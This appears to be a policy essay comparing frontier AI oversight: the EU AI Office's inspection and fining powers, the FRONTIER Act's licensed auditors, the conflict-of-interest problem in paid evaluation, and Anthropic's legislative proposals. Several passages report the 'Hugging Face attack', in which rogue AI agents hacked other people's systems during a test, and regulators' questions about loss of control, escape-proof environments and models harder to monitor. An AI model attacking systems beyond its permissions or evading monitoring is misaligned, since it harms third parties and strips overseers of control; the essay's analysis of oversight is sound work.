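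Attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws have so far failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reports Wiener's reaction. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53.

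On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace those laws. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in the same week that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Congress had not passed a law overriding SB 53 by early December.

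Some Democrats also want the federal government to take the lead. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two California representatives, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better. One national standard would spare companies from following three similar laws with different deadlines. But Congress might copy SB 53 and bar states from going further, which would prevent California from closing the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Democrats will have more say over such a law when they take control of both houses in January, but Trump would still have to sign it.

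## The European AI Office: a standing regulator with powers to inspect and fine

The AI Office in Brussels can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself, whereas the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53 has no power to demand more information. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can order a model off the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Four months later, the Office had questioned more than 30 companies, but the Commission had not fined any of them.

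### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, the company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, though the company can argue that its model doesn't. Companies with such models must also:

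- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the models, and the computers they run on, against attackers

The risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

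A company can reduce its obligations under SB 53 by rewriting its safety framework. In Europe it would still have to reduce systemic risk, because that duty comes from the AI Act. But the Act doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how much danger is acceptable. Companies mostly look to a voluntary code for those details.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on the drafts, and model developers had separate workshops. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

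Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must give the AI Office its safety framework. It must also submit a report, normally before it releases a model, explaining how it tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

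The company must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched properly and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, companies may use the second exception quite often.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

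| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then has to update the Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

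The five-day rule fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than SB 53 does, because under it a serious breach counts even if nobody gets hurt. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to officials in Brussels, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before going public. The officials did not say whether either company had met the code's deadline.

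### The staff and the outside experts

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

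A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The panel can request information and formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The members listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* include Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators METR sent to OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Office can therefore consult people who have seen how these companies work, but some may have to stay out of cases about companies they have advised.

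### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers become more severe in roughly the way Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, although it doesn't have to use them in strict order.

Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a company to supply documents and information. It can fine a company that refuses or that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. When House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, the company risked little by referring them to its blog posts, but a similar reply to the AI Office could lead to a fine.

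Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents aren't enough or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. METR had none of these rights at OpenAI, which had already deactivated the main model. The Commission could presumably order a company to turn such a model back on, provided it still existed.

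In May 2026, before the AI Office's powers took effect, Commission officials were planning a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make its Mythos model available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Since August, they have been able to demand access to a model they want to evaluate.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings for a fine.

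This emergency power could help with Tarn, the invented developer that skipped its virus test. If Tarn had signed the code, it would have to send the AI Office a report on its testing before the release. A specialist who noticed that the virus test was missing could ask the Commission to block the launch. But Tarn doesn't have to wait for the Office to read the report, so somebody there would have to notice the missing test quickly.

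Article 101 allows the Commission to fine companies. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply. After the Commission decides, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's court, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group, as it does in competition cases, the maximum fine would be:

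$403 billion × 0.03 ≈ $12.1 billion

That is roughly 12,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, about Gallagher's estimate for Anthropic in early 2026, the limit would be $600 million. Either company would take in enough revenue to cover its maximum fine in about 11 days, so the fine wouldn't ruin it. An order to withdraw its best model from the European market might cost more.

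### Whether the start date moved

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, as originally planned. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. It moved the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

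Companies get more time for models that were on the market before August 2025, with full enforcement beginning in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This makes little difference for the most advanced models, because the leading companies have replaced theirs several times since August 2025.

### Four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. MLex reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article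 55. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

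OpenAI and Anthropic had by then given the Office some documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Virkkunen said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. On October 9 the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

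The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In August, House Democrats had asked both companies a similar question about the number of incidents and had not received a full answer.

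On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". It had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluation, withdrawal order or fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

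The public can't tell how good the companies' replies were because the Commission, which has to protect business secrets, hasn't published the requests or the answers. It also declined to say which versions of the models are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. The public has learned far more about the Hugging Face attack from METR's report, even with its redactions, than from the AI Office. If the Commission fines a company, it will have to publish more of its reasoning.

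### Whether the Act covers a test

OpenAI may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for such work. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and an experimental model accounted for about 95% of the agents. Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews the exemption means the Act does not cover such testing.

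The Commission could rely on Article 55, which requires companies to assess systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But it is hard to see how that duty could apply to a model that never goes on sale.

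The other answer concerns the remaining 5% of the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, before the attack. If customers in Europe could already use that model, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the test came before its release. But GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the attack, and the Commission would still have to show that the attack revealed a breach of OpenAI's duties for that model.

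Timing is also a problem, because the attack ended in July and the fining power began in August. OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but it might argue that the Commission can't fine it for earlier conduct. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing an investigation on what the company did after August 2, including whether it improved its containment and answered questions truthfully.

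The exemption is reasonable for a university or start-up, which shouldn't need a compliance department to try out an idea. It makes less sense for a company running tens of thousands of agents that can attack other people's computers. If the courts read the exemption broadly, a frontier developer could do its most dangerous work before release without having to give the AI Office a safety assessment. SB 53 has weaknesses, but it does require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

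### Objections to the Office

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, thinks the Commission works too slowly for AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports him saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In the Office's defence, it sent its first requests 34 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, while California's attorney general took 71 days to serve a subpoena. However, those requests were general ones to the whole industry, and California sued OpenAI before the Commission opened any proceedings.

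A fine could take years. The Commission opened its first case against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million two years later. At that pace, a decision on OpenAI would come near the end of 2028, and an appeal would add more time. The emergency powers exist partly for this reason, but the Commission has not yet used them against an AI company.

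Expertise is another weakness. A safety unit of about 40 people has to keep up with every frontier developer that sells in Europe. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, though the Office would then have less time to find out whether a smaller company had caught up. The Office can hire outside experts, and Virkkunen has promised more capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* sets a target of having that capacity in operation by 2027.

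The Office also relies heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training. The Office already has the legal right to check much of this by evaluating models, and it has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But companies won't take the prospect of an evaluation seriously until the Office starts doing them.

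Some opponents of the Act worry more about its cost. Documentation and outside tests cost money, and companies may launch products late in Europe or not at all. In September, the New York Times reported that von der Leyen's commissioners had still not decided whether to strengthen regulation, partly because of the economic cost if other countries didn't follow. But for frontier developers, testing probably costs little compared with training a model, and most start-ups will never build a model with systemic risk. After the Hugging Face attack, Europe's Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained about the EU's "silence", not about too much regulation.

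The hardest problem may be political. The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose members also have to deal with Washington on trade and defence, and the first two companies likely to face formal investigations under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are both American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The commissioners had gone ahead with that fine despite his earlier criticism, and Virkkunen has said they will keep enforcing the AI Act. The Democrats' victory in the midterms may make enforcement easier, but Trump can still impose tariffs. An independent agency would be better protected from such threats.

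## Outside auditors: the FRONTIER Act and the problem of who pays

A regulator with a small staff, such as the European AI Office, can watch more companies if the law requires those companies to hire private auditors, as it does for financial accounts. In July 2026, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require this of the largest AI developers. The main difficulty, an old one, is that an auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it.

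### What an auditor would look at

Most outside checks of AI companies test what a model can do, and the evaluators usually get the same access as any customer. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader check, which they call frontier AI auditing. Auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices.

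At Tarn, the invented developer that skipped its virus test, auditors would test the model and also read the release checklist and ask for the logs of each test. They would interview staff about who can overrule a safety objection, and inspect the servers that hold the model's weights. They would check Tarn's records of how it uses its computing power, because a gap might point to an undisclosed model.

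Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A company's best-known product may be well guarded while an internal model has far wider permissions. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, most of the agents ran on an experimental model, so even a fully accurate audit of ChatGPT could have missed the danger. A small change, such as giving a model a new tool, can also make last month's audit out of date.

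### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how much to rely on their work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for the same purpose.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
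| 2. Moderate | Months, with samples of training and test logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware, and collusion |
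| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

They estimate very loosely that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 might be feasible in 2027 if investment began soon.

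They count one of METR's early reviews of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 looks closer to level 2, though it focused more on the pace of research than on the company's overall safety.

A level 1 audit might well miss Tarn's skipped test, because at that level auditors mostly take the company's word for what it did. At level 2 they would check whether staff had followed the release procedure. Level 2 seems the minimum a regulator should ask for if it wants to know whether a company keeps its promises, but it isn't enough if the regulator suspects the company of lying.

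Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that might carry them out. These ties are a reason to be careful with the paper's cost estimates, although he and his co-authors are frank about what the cheaper audits can't do.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two separate outside checks.

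The simpler one would apply to "large" developers, which had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. This would add the routine check on compliance that SB 53 lacks.

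The other check applies to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), starting a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and practices are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them, so a company could no longer protect itself by promising very little. The IVO could see unredacted records, question staff, and examine models that the company uses only internally.

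A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it plans to assess companies. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company didn't carry out.

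At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company could not remove material before anyone else saw the report, as OpenAI and Anthropic could with METR's reports. It would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it intends to do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company would also have to publish a redacted version of the report.

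The standard the IVO applies is the weakest part of the design. Protection against catastrophe is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly epidemic, and there's no accepted way to do that. Since AI companies expect enormous benefits, they could use this test to justify enormous risks. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, and a company choosing between them would prefer the one more likely to approve its model.

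The bill does fix a problem with SB 53's reporting rules. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. OpenAI would have found it very hard to argue that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify.

### What a company gains by passing, and what happens if it fails

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that passes would get no special legal protection, though the IVO would get immunity. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 proposal, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they volunteered for private certification.

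The act would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, a large benefit to developers whether they passed or failed their audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. General laws would remain in force, so California's attorney general could presumably still bring a case like the one he has brought against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue over violations.

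A company that refuses to hire an IVO, or denies it access, could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation. But a bad report is not itself a violation. The company must describe how it will respond, and the penalty clause does not clearly cover a company that does too little. The under secretary could write rules on when a company has to fix a problem, but without them the pressure to do so would come mainly from publicity.

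If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the training, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger persists. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could demand a quick hearing and then challenge a final order in court.

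These are serious powers, but they leave a gap in the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The secretary can shut down a model that might kill people soon, while a company with mediocre safeguards may face little more than another critical report six months later. At Tarn, an IVO would probably discover the skipped test, but it could stop the release only by persuading the secretary that catastrophe was imminent, which would be difficult without the test's results.

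Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, expects competing IVOs to improve their methods because they will be "accountable for real-world outcomes". That accountability works for risks that show up often, such as fraud or faulty wiring. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its clients happy for years before anyone had proof of its carelessness.

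The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. With so few companies to examine, competition among assessors seems to offer less than Fathom hopes. Both the government and the IVOs would have to find specialists.

### Where the bills stand

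LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The bill turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, and does not appear to have had a vote. If it doesn't pass by January 3, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

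A separate bill for mandatory safety reviews failed in the Senate on September 29, the day six companies signed the White House accord and promised to hire auditors. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, so we can't infer from the outcome how many senators support it. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiators might fail even to introduce a bipartisan bill before the midterms.

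### What happened when banks paid for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies show how badly licensed private evaluators can fail. Until the 1970s, agencies such as Moody's mostly sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. By the 2000s, a few large banks were packaging thousands of home loans into securities, and they needed top ratings to sell those securities. A bank that disliked one agency's assessment could go to another, and an agency generally earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating.

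In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received the top rating that year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. An analyst at its competitor Standard & Poor's wrote to a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The two agencies paid more than $2 billion to settle government claims over their ratings.

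Conflict of interest was only part of the cause. The agencies also based their models on the assumption that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, and many investors who had no such conflict believed the same. But an agency that questioned the assumption would have lost business to one that didn't.

The arrangement was much like the FRONTIER Act's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had officially recognised the main agencies since 1975, and many investors had to rely on their ratings, but the companies being examined still chose the examiner. An IVO's position could be worse, because it might have only two or three possible clients, and losing one could halve its income.

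The bill bans payments that depend on the result of an annual audit, which would remove one of the worst features of the ratings business. It has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. Even a flat fee doesn't stop an auditor from worrying whether the client will hire it again.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

Licensing auditors lets a government exclude firms that are incompetent or too close to the industry. It works better if someone also inspects the auditors' work. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which reviews samples of audits and can penalise audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. Inspection doesn't prevent every poor audit.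 The accounting board still found significant deficiencies in 39% of the audits it examined in 2024, though it deliberately picks many of the riskier ones.

**Assignment by a public body** takes the choice of auditor away from the company. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities. Under the final law, the SEC had to study the idea first, and it never introduced such a system. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. According to The Decoder, under its framework for legislation, evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping". Companies would have good reason to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor security, but they could do so without choosing their own auditor.

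Under **pooled fees**, every company would pay into a fund, and a public body would use it to pay the auditors. The accounting oversight board gets most of its budget from fees on listed companies. Brundage and colleagues require payment from a source other than the audited company only at level 3 and above, though they want alternatives to company payment explored urgently. The FRONTIER Act makes large developers pay the government a registration fee, so Congress could collect the money for audits the same way.

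An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence for assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied 473 factories and changed the rules for a randomly chosen group. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reported that auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Factories in that group then cut their pollution.

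The economists changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. It's also easier to repeat a measurement at a chimney than to check a judgement about catastrophic risk. But an inspector could repeat many parts of an AI audit, such as checking whether a test took place, and the experiment suggests that auditors behave better when they expect their work to be rechecked.

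**Liability** would make a careless auditor pay for some of the harm, but under the FRONTIER Act nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable because a small nonprofit could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not be able to buy insurance. But the bill also sets no fines for IVOs, so the main penalty is losing the licence. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at several times its fee, which would give it a financial reason to be careful without making the work impossible.

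Assignment and pooled fees look like the most valuable additions because they deal with the conflict of interest directly. They would also cost little. Very large developers spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even $10 million a year in audits would add only about 0.3% to that.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Another way to pay an outside judge is in advance, as Meta did when it put money for its Oversight Board into a trust. Meta therefore can't withhold a fee after an unwelcome decision, but it can still decline to add more when the money runs low.

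Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's other advice. In 2023, for example, the board told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but rejected the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

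The board says Meta has consistently carried out the binding decisions. In December 2025 it also reported that Meta had implemented about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable record for advice Meta was free to reject, though a small change to a help page counts equally with a major change of policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board, which later criticised it for acting hastily. The board couldn't restore the old rules, though it could still rule on posts under the new ones.

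In 2026 members of the board argued that AI companies should copy this model, because the public can't rely on companies and governments alone. The model could work well for disputes about what a chatbot may say or whose account a company may close, because users could bring complaints, the evidence would be easy to share, and the company could reverse a mistake.

Meta's Oversight Board is a poorer model for overseeing dangerous AI capabilities. Its members can look at a disputed post themselves, but they would need an auditor's access to know whether a company had skipped a virus test. They would also need the power to make binding decisions about releases in advance, which is a much bigger concession than Meta has made. A company that sincerely made that concession would have a more independent version of OpenAI's safety committee, which would be worth having where no law exists.

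### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would go further than the FRONTIER Act. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," Amodei wrote, because a single company that defects can endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants:

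- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
- Evaluators work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A speed limit prevents AI systems from improving themselves without people involved.
- The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

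The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure for this, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions.

Evaluators inside the company would see problems that a visitor misses, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. Bank supervisors have used resident examiners for decades, and their experience suggests that people who share an office with a company for years may start to see things its way. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank, and later released recordings of their meetings. The New York Fed denied that she lost her job because of her findings, and her lawsuit failed. To reduce the risk of evaluators growing too close to the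 company, they should probably rotate, and somebody other than the company should employ them.

Six weeks earlier, a leak had revealed a much more cautious bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's contents.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's November principles |
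|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Licensed IVOs | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators inside companies |
| What the government can block | Training, release and internal use | Release or use | Training, release and internal use |
| When it can block | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same, for a shorter list of dangers | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
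| Limits on pace | None | None reported | A waiting period and industry-wide limits |

The draft would also have overridden some state laws and allowed laboratories to pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. The two bills share most of the threshold for blocking a model, so the threshold can't account for the whole difference between them.

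Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas about pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

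The November principles did little better in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Axios reported that President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related objection in September. He agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and didn't think its chief executive should decide how to slow it.

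The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of the biggest companies, so audits are not a convincing example of regulatory capture in which Anthropic seeks rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Capture is a more plausible concern with a limit on the whole industry's pace, because a rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the leader in front. The proposed waiting period would instead bind whichever company had the strongest new model, which would often be Anthropic.

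Capture could also mean that a company helps write a law too weak to constrain it. The leaked draft is better evidence for this than anything in the November essay. Congress can use Amodei's ideas without trusting his motives, but it should be most careful about the details that an audited company would want to decide for itself, such as who chooses the evaluator and how much proof the government needs before it can act.
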